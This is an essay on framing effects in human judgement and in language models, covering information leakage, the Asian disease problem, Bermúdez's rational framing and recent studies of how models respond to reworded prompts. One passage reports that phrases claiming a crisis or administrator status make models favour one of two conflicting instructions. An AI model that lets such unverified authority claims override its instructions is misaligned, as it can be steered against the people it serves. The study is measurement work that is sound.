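### Reading less than the evidence would justify

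These calculations assume that speakers' habits are fixed, as Good's and Blackwell's theorems do. But sellers choose their words based on how they expect hearers to respond. If sellers know that hearers ignore frames, they have no reason to manipulate the frames.

Suppose a clinic earns 4 for every patient who switches. Left to themselves, its staff talk like the doctor in the example, and a quarter of patients hear "15% die" and stay. Training and supervising the staff to always say "85% survive" costs 0.6 per patient. If patients always act on "85% survive", this script brings in an extra 0.25 × 4 = 1 per patient, so the clinic pays for it and the frame stops carrying information.

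If patients rely on an assistant that publicly commits to acting on "85% survive" slightly less than 60% of the time, the script would yield slightly less than 0.6, too little to make it worth using. The staff would therefore keep talking naturally, and patients would gain just under 0.54 on average. With an assistant that never acted on the frame, the staff would also talk naturally, but patients would gain nothing.

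The commitment is hard to keep. Once the clinic has dropped its script, "85% survive" is good evidence again, and the assistant would do better in each case by acting on it. But if it did so every time, the clinic would go back to the script. With no commitment on either side, the clinic and the assistant would settle at a point where 47% of clinics use the script and patients gain nothing from the frame.

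Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse this trade-off in a more general model. One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites by what it finds on them. Each website has a true relevance *η* and a gaming ability *γ*, and the search engine sees only

*x* = *η* + *kβγ*,

where *β* is how strongly the ranking responds to *x*, and *k* is how easy manipulation is in general. The more weight the search engine puts on *x*, the more gaming *x* contains.

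In Frankel and Kartik's illustration, a designer who overlooks gaming sets *β* at 1. As website owners respond, she re-estimates the weight and may settle at 0.7, which the data now justify. They prove that she would rank websites more accurately by committing to a lower weight, perhaps 0.6. She would then have to leave some information unused, because the data would be clean enough to justify about 0.75. Going slightly below 0.7 helps because it reduces gaming immediately and sacrifices almost no accuracy, since 0.7 was already the best response to the data.

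The model does not generally support ignoring data altogether. In a simple case, where relevance and gaming ability vary equally and independently and *k* is 1, the average squared error is 1 whether the designer ignores *x* or sets *β* to 1. The error is 0.32 at the weight she would settle on and 0.29 at the best weight she could commit to. But as manipulation gets easier, the best weight moves towards zero. A company that writes its own brochures can replace "15% die" with "85% survive" with almost no effort, so frames in advertising may deserve very little weight.

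The argument also requires a hearer with influence. Frankel and Kartik point out that a single bank that underuses credit data only puts itself at a competitive disadvantage. Similarly, one patient who resolves to ignore frames won't change how a clinic trains its staff, but an assistant that millions of patients consult might.

### Whether people discount frames when they should

People respond less to frames when the speaker is an opponent. In *From preference shifts to information leaks*, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) ran six preregistered experiments with 1,211 participants, using frames such as a 90% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing. To make the frames less informative, they made the speaker seem less free to choose the wording in some conditions, and made the speaker and hearer competitors instead of collaborators in others. Competition consistently shrank the framing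 effect, whether the same people or different people saw the two frames. Limiting the speaker's choice shrank it only occasionally, mostly when the same people saw both.

In one experiment in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* (Leong, 2020), 439 students rated a basketball player who had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some read that a fellow recruiter had chosen the wording, and others that a computer had picked it at random. The framing effect was about as large with the computer's wording as with the recruiter's, even though the random choice gave students no information about the player.

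Two further experiments used a package of ground beef with a torn label. A friend described the beef as "85% lean". In one version, the tear had removed the words about fat, so he had little choice but to describe it that way. In another, it had removed the words about leanness, so he had gone out of his way to mention leanness. Other participants read the matching versions for "15% fat". Where the label was torn made no detectable difference to how people responded.

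Leong then had 73 pairs of students play a game. The speaker saw two cups of water and described one to the hearer by how full or how empty it was. The hearer guessed whether that cup was fuller or emptier than the other, which only the speaker could see. For the first 16 rounds, both players scored when the guess was right. For the next 16, the speaker scored only when the guess was wrong.

| | Shared interests | Opposed interests |
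|---|---|---|
| Speakers' frames that fitted the leakage pattern | 75% | 49% |
| Hearers who guessed "fuller" after a "full" frame | 76% | 51% |
| Hearers who guessed "fuller" after an "empty" frame | 33% | 50% |
| Correct guesses | 77.6% | 54.3% |

When speakers and hearers had opposing interests, speakers stopped revealing the answer through their choice of frame, and hearers stopped drawing inferences from it. Leong reports a similar result for defaults from an experiment by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald, in which people accepted the default 90% of the time when the person setting it shared their interests and 58% of the time when that person did not. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) warn that a government's attempts to influence citizens through framing may fail for this reason when its interests differ from theirs.

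The game leaves some doubt about what the hearers understood. They learned after every round whether they had guessed correctly, and the competitive rounds always came second, so without reasoning about the speaker's motives, they may have noticed that the frames no longer predicted anything. The code they used when cooperating was also less natural than it looks. When Leong asked 49 new pairs to guess about the hidden cup instead, they were as likely to settle on the reverse code as on the usual one.

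Still, both sets of experiments found that people are better at discounting an opponent's words than words chosen by chance. Sher and McKenzie suggested in 2006 that people might keep responding to a frame they know is uninformative for the same reason that Sue may still look happy to Bob when he knows a nervous disorder turns up the corners of her mouth. Leong similarly suspects that people read frames too automatically for an explicit explanation to interfere.

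In the treatment example, that habit hurts a patient who hears "85% survive" because of a coin toss but responds as if the doctor had chosen the words. She switches half the time and loses an average of 1 each time she does, so merging the frames would leave her 0.5 better off on average.

### Stating the background instead

If the doctor tells the patient that 80% of people survive on the standard treatment, she knows the new one is better and switches. If he tells her that 90% do, she stays. The comparison is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her on average, more than five times what the frame was worth. The frame adds nothing to what she now knows about survival, so she loses nothing by merging the descriptions. Likewise, Leong and colleagues found that the wording had less effect on basketball fans, who already knew what a typical record looked like.

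Neutral wording alone is a poorer remedy. A doctor who says "85% survive and 15% die" has removed the hint without supplying the fact it hinted at, and the patient is back at 0. Such wording can remove a framing effect, but people who give the same answer to every frame may do so because they have lost information. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Kühberger of the Asian disease problem, in which people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble, with 600 lives at stake. The effect vanished when he completed the description of the certain outcome, changing "200 people will be saved" to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved".

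Background figures are also more reliable than wording when the speaker is selling a treatment. Both of his descriptions are true, so he can choose the more attractive one without being caught in a lie, whereas a patient can check a survival rate. He can still compare his treatment with an old one that few doctors use, but then the patient can learn something from his choice of comparison. An honest doctor's wording may also tell her about more than survival. If he says "15% die" because he is worried about the side effects, a patient who knows both survival rates would still lose information by ignoring his wording.

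## When wording changes what people value, not what they believe

A patient who takes a hint from her doctor's wording changes her mind about how good a treatment is, but not about how much she would mind a bad result. Other frames seem to change how people value outcomes without giving them any new information about those outcomes.

### The Asian disease problem

The best-known example is a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. Participants chose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical outbreak of an unusual Asian disease that was expected to kill 600 people in the United States. Some read how many people each programme would save, and others read how many would die.

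| Frame | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 probability that no people will be saved |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 probability that 600 people will die |

Both rows describe the same pair of programmes, and each programme saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and only 22% did when they read about deaths, according to the figures in *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013).

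Information leakage explains the treatment example fairly well but is harder to apply here. The speaker describes both programmes in the same terms, so if "will be saved" hints that things are going better than people feared, the hint favours both equally. McKenzie and colleagues therefore regard a leakage explanation as unproved. To prove it, one would have to show that speakers tend to describe the programmes' outcomes as lives saved when some fact favours the certain programme over the gamble. An official who privately prefers the safe course might talk that way, but nobody has shown that officials do.

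The effect is also less consistent than its fame suggests. McKenzie and colleagues note that it changes when the probabilities are low, or when people read the percentage of lives saved instead of the number.

### Do the two versions mean the same thing?

Several researchers have argued that the two versions were never equivalent. If so, people who answer them differently haven't broken description invariance at all.

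Kühberger objects that the original problem fully describes the gamble but not the certain outcome. When he completed the description of the certain outcome, the framing effect vanished. In *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, he adds that deleting outcomes from the description of the gamble also changes the effect radically.

Later experiments support only part of this. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the effect on samples of 906 and 521 people. They report that the usual pattern can grow, disappear or reverse, depending on whether the descriptions mention the good outcomes, the bad ones or both. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the work with 1,697 American adults. Of these, 477 chose between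 options with complete descriptions, and their choices still depended on the frame. Even a complete description can be framed in different ways, because it can give the numbers of people who will and won't be saved or the numbers who will and won't die.

Mandel (2014) proposed that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", just as someone who says she has two spare children's tickets might have three. On this reading, 250 people might be saved under the certain programme in one frame, while 450 might die under it in the other, so it makes sense to choose the programme in the first frame and avoid it in the second.

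He tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme in the lives-saved frame and 26% in the deaths frame. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In his two most recent classes, totalling 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and 25% chose to let 400 die for certain.

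Mandel also asked people what they thought the numbers meant in a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. The usual effect appeared among those who took the number in the certain option as a minimum, but not among those who took it as exact. Participants answered this question after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, notes that other psychologists have failed to confirm Mandel's results.

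Choices between money gambles are also hard to explain with the "at least" reading. Kahneman and Tversky found a similar effect in 1979 when people chose between a sure sum and a gamble, with the same final amounts presented either as additions to a small gift or as deductions from a larger one. McKenzie and colleagues find the "at least" reading implausible there. Someone who is offered a sure $500 doesn't usually suppose that it might be $600.

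Geurts (2011) made a different argument, starting from the premise that two phrases with the same meaning should be interchangeable inside a longer sentence. But "It's good that 200 people will be saved" is natural to say about the certain programme, while "It's good that 400 people will die" is monstrous. Geurts concluded that logically equivalent frames can differ in meaning, and that description invariance is therefore the wrong standard.

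The sentences clearly differ, but that difference may not give an official a reason to choose a different programme. McKenzie and colleagues raise this objection, saying they can't see what a difference in meaning adds to the case unless it also conveys different information. One possible answer is that "good" directs attention to whichever outcome the sentence mentions, and people have reasons to welcome the 200 survivals and to regret the 400 deaths. The frames would then matter because of the reasons they bring to mind, and the dispute would no longer be about the meaning of "200".

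### When neither option is better

Even if the two versions mean the same thing and convey the same information, a person whose values favour neither programme could answer them differently without making a mistake.

McKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with options scored on two attributes. For example, a patient might score treatments for pain relief and convenience. She thinks a point of pain relief is worth between two and three points of convenience, but has no more exact figure in mind.

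| Treatment | Pain relief | Convenience | Total if relief counts double | Total if relief counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Q | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| R | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

P beats Q whichever weight she uses. But R beats P if relief counts double, and P beats R if it counts triple, so her values don't rank P against R. She isn't indifferent between them either, since raising R's convenience to 7.6 still wouldn't make it better than P. If one leaflet leads her to choose P and another leads her to choose R, neither choice is a mistake, but choosing Q when she could have had P would be a mistake whichever leaflet she read.

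Values can also conflict. Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, use Sartre's example of a student who must choose between supporting his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He accepts his duties as a son and as a citizen, but has no further principle for choosing between them. An official facing the Asian disease problem might be in a similar position. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that she could aim either to guarantee that some people survive, which favours the certain programme, or to give everyone a chance of surviving, which favours the gamble. Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors would be indifferent, because the experimenters made the averages equal.

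None of this explains why talk of lives saved should push people towards the certain programme in particular, or gives them a reason to follow the frame. The patient could have chosen between P and R by tossing a coin and done equally well. The leakage argument does give a reason, since a patient who ignores an informative frame may end up with the worse treatment.

Choices that are each harmless can also leave someone worse off when combined. Suppose the patient starts with a treatment that scores 4 for relief and 7.9 for convenience. Her values permit her to swap it for P, and then to swap P for a treatment that scores 4 for relief and 7.1 for convenience. After both swaps, she has the same pain relief as at the start and less convenience.

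McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, citing the pair of money gambles that left most people $10 worse off in either case. Those people broke the rule of dominance, which prohibits choosing an option that is sometimes worse than another and never better. The rule doesn't depend on complete preferences, so having incomplete ones doesn't justify breaking it. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such traps are common outside the laboratory, and they think people also protect themselves by sticking to earlier choices, even arbitrary ones. That protection requires memory, so a medical assistant that starts afresh in every conversation could approve both of the patient's swaps.

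### Frames that bring out different reasons

In *Rational framing effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that people can knowingly value the same outcome in two different ways and be right to do so.

One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king in Aeschylus's play. Agamemnon's fleet is on its way to Troy but has no wind. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis will release the ships only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. Bermúdez gives him these preferences, where ≻ means "is preferred to":

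Following Artemis's Will ≻ Failing his Ships and People ≻ Murdering his Daughter

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. In general, a person has what Bermúdez calls quasi-cyclical preferences if

*F*₁(*o*) ≻ *a* ≻ *F*₂(*o*)

and the person knows that *F*₁ and *F*₂ are two ways of framing one outcome, *o*. Bermúdez denies that these preferences form a circle like Maurice's, because he thinks people always choose between outcomes as they frame them and never between bare outcomes.

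Bermúdez's argument that such preferences can be rational starts from how people make hard decisions. They have to work out what their options are and find reasons for and against each one, whereas textbook decision theory assumes that they already have a list of options and a ranking of them. They should look for all the reasons that bear on a complicated choice, and Bermúdez thinks some reasons are visible only from within a particular frame. Agamemnon can't feel the full force of his duty to the fleet while he thinks of the sacrifice as murder. If he does justice to both frames, he may end up with quasi-cyclical preferences, which Bermúdez says "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them".

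The same pattern appears in everyday decisions. Someone may prefer another hour in bed to the results of a fitness regime, but prefer resisting temptation to the hour in bed. Both descriptions apply to getting up to exercise, and thinking of it as resisting temptation may get her to do it. Bermúdez cites a 1975 experiment by Mischel and Baker in which children could have a small treat at once or wait for a larger one. Children told to think of marshmallows as "white, puffy clouds" and pretzels as "little, brown logs" waited 13 minutes on average, while those who thought about how chewy or crunchy the treats were waited 5. The children learned nothing useful about marshmallows from the comparison with clouds, so the experiment is good evidence that a frame can change how much something attracts a person. It doesn't show that any child held both valuations at once.

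Bermúdez does not extend this defence to the classic experiments. He thinks people in those studies usually fail to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, and give up their conflicting responses when told. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks Bermúdez is too cautious and that the defence may cover many of the standard laboratory cases.

Allowing preferences over framed outcomes may already permit too much, because someone with circular preferences could do as Maurice does and divide the options until no circle remains. Lau points out in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle* that if frames are among the things people choose between, rational framing effects no longer conflict with description invariance.

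Bermúdez sets two conditions. First, the frames must not contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. Second, the situation must be complicated enough to justify a many-sided response. But the patient who lost $2,000 to the broker meets the first condition, because "85% survive" and "15% die" are consistent and true. Only the second could rule her out, and Bermúdez gives no precise test for it.

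### One ranking or two

In the twenty-seven commentaries published alongside Bermúdez's article, several critics accept that frames affect people's emotions, desires and reasons, but deny that frames affect preferences in the way he describes.

Dohrn explains in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* (2024) that Guala treats a preference as a ranking a person reaches after taking everything into account. Agamemnon can want both to save the expedition and to spare his daughter, and these conflicting desires can persist after he has decided. His preference is the ranking he reaches by weighing them, and he doesn't have one until he has done so.

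Dohrn gives a reason to use the word "preference" as Guala does, even if the disagreement is only about the word. Preferences are supposed to guide choice and to explain it afterwards. In another of Bermúdez's examples, Shakespeare's Macbeth murders King Duncan to take his throne, which is evidence that he preferred killing Duncan to sparing him. Bermúdez says Macbeth also preferred, under another frame, to do his duty to the king, and offers his later remorse as a sign of it. But Macbeth would feel the same remorse if he had changed his mind, or if he had a strong wish to be loyal that was outweighed by his ambition.

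Bermúdez defines quasi-cyclical preferences so that the agent must know both frames describe the same thing. Agamemnon, for example, knows that the sacrifice and the murder are one act. Fisher objects, as Dohrn also reports, that to know this Agamemnon must already be able to think about the act without relying on either frame. Once he can do that, Fisher argues, rationality commits him to forming a single preference about it with all his reasons in view. Participants who see only one version of the Asian disease problem could say they never had the chance to do this, but Agamemnon can't, because his preferences count as quasi-cyclical only if he knows the two descriptions refer to one act.

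Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, think Bermúdez has confused preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. To use invented numbers, suppose that saving the expedition is worth 8 to Agamemnon, that killing his daughter is worth −10, and that refusing is worth 0 on both counts. If he thinks only about the expedition, he prefers the sacrifice, 8 to 0. If he thinks only about his daughter, he prefers refusing, 0 to −10. These preferences seem contradictory if each is read as a ranking of the whole act. Added together, the values give the sacrifice −2, so he should refuse. A buyer who likes a car's engine but dislikes its price faces the same kind of decision, which can be described without a new theory of preference. Weisel and Zultan accept that a frame can change how someone perceives a particular aspect, and that some framing effects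 can't be broken down into separate aspects like these.

Bermúdez answered the commentators in *Frames and rationality* (2022). In the central passage, which Dohrn quotes, he agrees that people have frame-relative reasons and desires but denies that they can always combine them into one frame-neutral preference. Some reasons have force only inside their frame, "so that stepping back from the frame weakens their hold". If that is true of Agamemnon, adding 8 and −10 is misleading, because he can't feel the full force of both values from any single point of view. Bermúdez also says that preferences are psychological states that behavior needn't reveal, and that a rational person can have more than one ranking that takes everything into account.

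Dohrn finds this reply ambiguous. A reason might stop influencing people who step back from the frame because they are forgetful or easily swayed, and then the remedy is to remember it. Or it might be a reason that anyone who steps back would fail to treat as it deserves. Bermúdez needs something like the second reading, but the observation that reasons lose their influence outside their frames supports only the first. And even if some reasons can't enter a frame-neutral ranking, it doesn't follow that people have framed preferences, because their rankings might simply leave those reasons out.

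Dohrn also uses one of Bermúdez's own arguments against him. Bermúdez accepts that ordinary cyclical preferences are irrational, because whatever such a person chooses, she prefers something else. Agamemnon is in the same position, and he knows it while he is choosing. If he sacrifices Iphigenia, he prefers refusing over murdering her, and if he refuses, he prefers following Artemis over failing his ships.

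This last objection seems to me[...]

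## How far language models treat different wordings as the same

People respond to how a description is framed partly because the framing conveys information and partly because it brings different reasons to mind. Language models learn from text written by people, so they could learn to respond in either way. They could also reduce differently framed descriptions to the same facts and ignore the framing. Researchers investigate this by studying models' answers and internal representations.

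A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates each vector using information from the other tokens. The vectors at each layer are the model's internal representation of the text at that layer. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for each token that could come next.

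Suppose a very small model represents "85% survive" as (0.85, 1) and "15% die" as (0.85, −1), where the first number is the survival rate and the second is the frame. The two descriptions share part of their representation, but the second number still distinguishes them. Whether the frame affects the answer depends on the later layers. If they use only the first number when giving advice, a patient gets the same advice either way, though the model could still use the second to answer a question about the doctor's wording.

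The model has merged the descriptions only if it keeps no difference between them that later layers can use, for instance if it represents both as (0.85, 0). Two wordings can therefore share a representation, or get the same answer, even if the model still distinguishes them. Different answers are more conclusive, because if a model's answers depend on the frame by more than chance, information about the frame must have reached the output.

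### What predicting the next word rewards

Most of a model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. People write mostly the same things after "85% survive" as after "15% die", such as details of the trial or the side effects. A model of limited size predicts better if it learns these patterns once and applies them to both descriptions. Likewise, a model that has learned from English text what happens in a mill can use that knowledge to predict French text about a *moulin*.

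But the model also predicts better if it retains which description it was given. Suppose better and worse treatments are equally common, and the doctor says "85% survive" for 90% of the better ones and 60% of the worse ones, and "15% die" for the rest. His next word is "recommended" if the new treatment is better and "unsuitable" if it is worse. A model that retains the description can give "recommended" a probability of 0.6 after "85% survive" and 0.2 after "15% die", while a model that has merged the two descriptions has to give it 0.5 both times.

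The usual training penalty is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In this example, the average penalty is 1 bit with merging and about 0.91 bits without it, so keeping the frame lowers the penalty by about 0.09 bits. Keeping information about which language the text is in lowers it much more. More French usually follows a French sentence, and a model without that information would have to spread its probability over every language it had learned.

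Training a model to predict text rewards it for keeping any feature of wording that improves its predictions, whether or not that feature should affect a decision. The patient who wrote "can u put me down for the new treatment" will probably write her next message in the same style. Using that style helps the model predict the message, even if her spelling should not affect her place on the waiting list. Developers can add invariance training later to suppress such differences, but they risk suppressing useful ones too.

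### What languages share inside a model

Models trained on different languages can arrive at partly similar representations. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of BERT, an older model trained to predict hidden words in a passage. One version was trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. The researchers gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences. Because the arrangement of numbers in each model's vectors is arbitrary, they used half the sentences to find the rotation that best aligned one model's vectors with another's, then measured the match on the other half.

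The average correlation, measured against a baseline of untrained models, rose from 0.05 in the first layer to 0.15 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.12 in the last. These correlations are weak, but nobody trained the models to resemble each other, so the most likely reason for the similarity is that the same structure helps predict words in all three languages.

A correlation doesn't show that a model uses what the languages share. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the vectors in EuroLLM while it was translating. EuroLLM has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained mainly on European languages. In the paper's illustration, the model has to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. Partway through, the researchers replace the vectors for the Estonian word with averages from other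 prompts, in which the model was translating the word for "mill" from Spanish into English and from Polish into Russian. The model then writes *moulin*, French for "mill", although neither Estonian nor French contributed to those averages.

The researchers ran the test on 256 pairs of nouns at 26 points during training. From early in training, the replacement produced the intended word at least about as often as an ordinary translation request did for most pairs of languages. Some languages were better aligned with the shared representation than others. The model largely failed even at ordinary translation for Welsh and Swahili, which were not in its training data.

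Some of the apparent gains came from a change in behaviour rather than better translation. On its own, the model translated the French word *femme* as "woman" where the test expected "wife", and left *coin* unchanged where the test expected "corner". Averaging over languages that use separate words for "woman" and "wife" can select one sense. This helps a translator who wants that sense, but removes an ambiguity that a French speaker might have intended.

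The experiment also shows that the model distinguishes between languages. When the researchers replaced the concept, the model still answered in French.

### What stays separate

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) tried to separate language from meaning directly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B (the last number in each name is the parameter count in billions). They used LEACE, which makes the smallest change to a set of vectors that stops any linear classifier from telling the languages apart. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

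The researchers used LEACE, a linear method, to remove language information from the models' sentence vectors, fitting it to 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages. Sentences in those languages then mixed together, and translations of the same sentence resembled each other more than different sentences in one language did. Sentences in six other languages still clustered somewhat by language. The experiment found a large part shared across languages and a language part that could be removed, but it didn't show that the removal was complete, since the models may also encode language in non-linear ways that LEACE can miss.

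Even the shared part differed between languages. The researchers replaced it with the matching part from an English translation of the same question, then added back the original question's language-specific part. Accuracy rose by up to 11.2 percentage points, and the models mostly kept answering in the user's language. If the models had already merged each question with its English translation, the replacement would have changed nothing. But aligning languages can also make a model lose some of its knowledge of particular cultures.

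Researchers can easily detect some differences in a model's vectors but have little control over what the model writes when they use them. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, studied eight languages in three models of similar size. They averaged the differences between the vectors of translated words to find a direction for each pair of languages, such as English to French. These directions separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. Most of the directions were nearly independent, with more overlap between related languages. Moving the vectors along these directions changed the probabilities of words but had only a limited effect on the generated text.

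Sharing can also carry associations from one language into another. To isolate this effect, *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 40 small models with 310 million parameters each. Some trained only on English, and others also trained on one of eight other languages. In the strictest comparison, both models trained on the same amount of English, from different documents, and the bilingual model also trained on its second language.

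The researchers lined up each pair of models using 3,000 common English words, and compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 scales, such as red to white. A model might place "wedding dress" nearer to red if it had also learned a language whose speakers associate weddings with that colour. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed more from the English-only models than English-only models with different random starting points differed from each other. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers.

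Some estimates for individual languages were imprecise, and these models are tiny by commercial standards. The result also concerns the positions of concepts, not the answers a user would receive. But it means a representation shared by several languages need not be neutral between them. Two models can place the concepts in the same English sentence differently because of what else they have learned.

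### Telling information from noise

Suppose a model recommends a treatment more often when the prompt includes "85% survive" than when it includes "15% die". If this is because the model infers from the survival wording that the old treatment does worse, the difference should disappear when the prompt also includes either the old treatment's survival rate or an explanation that a coin toss decided the wording.

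If the gap remains after both changes, the model is probably responding to the words themselves rather than to anything they reveal about the treatment. If the gap has no consistent direction across similar questions, it looks more like noise. The coin-toss test has a weakness, because Leong's students responded even to wording picked at random, and a model could have learned to do the same from human text.

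Most recent experiments on models include neither test, but their designs still give some clues.

Developers often use one language model as a judge to grade another's answers. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how far a judge's grades depend on the wording of its instructions. For each grading task, they gave GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL the original instructions and four paraphrases written by another model. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

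In the paper's headline result, kappa is 0.89 when a judge receives identical instructions five times and falls to 0.24 when the wording varies. When the researchers held the model fixed and varied only the wording, kappa fell less, averaging 0.40 and ranging from 0.15 to 0.90 across models and tasks. The 0.24 lies between the paper's figures for yes-or-no tasks (0.21) and other tasks (0.28), and all three probably include disagreement between models as well as between wordings. For a developer who uses a single judge, 0.40 is the more relevant figure.

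Human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases scored 0.80. Disagreement between people, as well as between wordings, lowers that score, so the comparison seems to favor the models. However, kappa can be negative, and the researchers rescaled the human scores to run from 0 to 1. If they used the simplest formula, (κ + 1)/2, and left the models' scores alone, the comparable human score would be 0.60, still well above 0.40.

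Randomness in how a model picks its words can lower agreement as much as rewording the instructions. The researchers had set the temperature, which controls this randomness, close to zero. When they raised it to 0.7 and kept the instructions identical, kappa was 0.39.

Some of the paraphrases also change the task. One set of instructions for grading answers from 1 to 10 lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A supposed paraphrase lists coherence, informativeness and how well the answer meets the user's needs. A careful human might well grade the same answer differently under the two lists. The models' kappa on this task was only 0.28.

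Other differences are subtler. Judges were asked in one prompt whether a response is "understandable" and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Subasic and colleagues suggest that the longer phrase may imply a higher standard. If it does, a judge that answers yes less often to the longer phrase is responding to that standard, and other judges should shift in the same direction.

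Differences in the information conveyed by the wording are a less convincing explanation for the results on factual correctness. All five prompts ask the judge, in nearly the same terms, to compare an answer with the correct one, yet kappa was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. A better test would give every judge the same detailed grading scale and tell it that the rest of the wording was chosen at random. It would then be hard to justify any remaining disagreement by pointing to the wording.

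Such disagreement can change which model appears best. When a judge ranked four models by the correctness of their answers to reading questions, rank positions changed in 43% of comparisons between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. Subasic and colleagues conclude that newer models have the same problem, but they base this on how often GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agree, which doesn't measure how either model responds to rewording.

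Models respond to social cues more consistently. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, gave five publicly downloadable models pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions. For example, one instruction was to describe only the educational value of a museum's night events, and the other to describe only their entertainment value. Without further cues, the models usually tried to do both.

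The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases before the second instruction, such as a claim to be in a crisis or to be the model's administrator. The models followed that instruction more often, and the kinds of phrase that worked best on one model tended to work best on the others, a pattern that noise would not produce across five models. Part of this response is sensible, since a user who calls one of two requests urgent has indicated which matters more. But agreement between models doesn't prove that the response is justified, because models trained on similar text can acquire the same flaws.

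### Questions that suggest an answer

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) used 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and robotics to test whether a question's wording can pull a model towards a wrong answer. In one case, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and the model has to classify the legal issue. The correct label is "courts". The researchers asked the model whether this was a courts question, a consumer question and so on, in positive and negative forms. Some versions also drew attention to a fact that favoured one label.

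Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered questions about the cases from law, medicine and finance. On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models scored between 55% and 62%. Their scores rose to between 70% and 90% when the question named the correct option, and ranged from 48% to 62% when it named a wrong one. Seven of the nine scored lower when the question named a wrong option than when it was neutral.

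The models answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version correctly for even one case. That standard is severe because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get a perfect score on only 53% of cases. The result therefore reflects the models' low average accuracy as much as their inconsistency.

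The errors clustered in particular cases, though. On the multiple-choice questions, models got every version of a case right at least several hundred thousand times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. Some cases were evidently easy enough that no wording misled the model, while in others the wording could change the answer.

A hint in the question could explain much of this. Someone who asks "Is this a consumer question?" probably suspects that it is, and in ordinary conversation that suspicion is some evidence. In this test the hint was not evidence for the named option, because the researchers chose which options to name and named wrong ones more often than right ones. A model that tended to agree with the hint would therefore score worse here, even if the same tendency might help it elsewhere.

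Telling the model that the option in the question was picked at random would separate the two cases. If accuracy on the misleading questions then rose to the neutral level, the model had been responding to the user's apparent belief. Otherwise, the wording was influencing the model even when it didn't indicate what the user believed. The negative questions need a separate check because "yes" is an ambiguous reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?", which can confuse people too.

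### A pronoun for someone else

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) kept the question the same and changed only the sentence before it. Five open models had to choose "he" or "she" for a mechanic who had called a customer to say the repair was complete. In some trials, an earlier sentence referred to the customer's car as "his" or "her" car. The models tended to choose the pronoun that matched the customer's gender, although it is not evidence of the mechanic's.

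Without the earlier sentence, four of the five models chose "she" more often for roles that people associate with women. Adding the sentence mostly removed this pattern. The researchers also tested whether each model had a fixed leaning for each sentence that the earlier pronoun only raised or lowered. They statistically ruled this out for 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model.

The researchers did not test people, who might also be swayed when they have to choose a pronoun with no evidence of gender. The models' behaviour might even be good prediction if writers who mention one woman are more likely to mention another, though the first mention would then be information about the text rather than about the mechanic.

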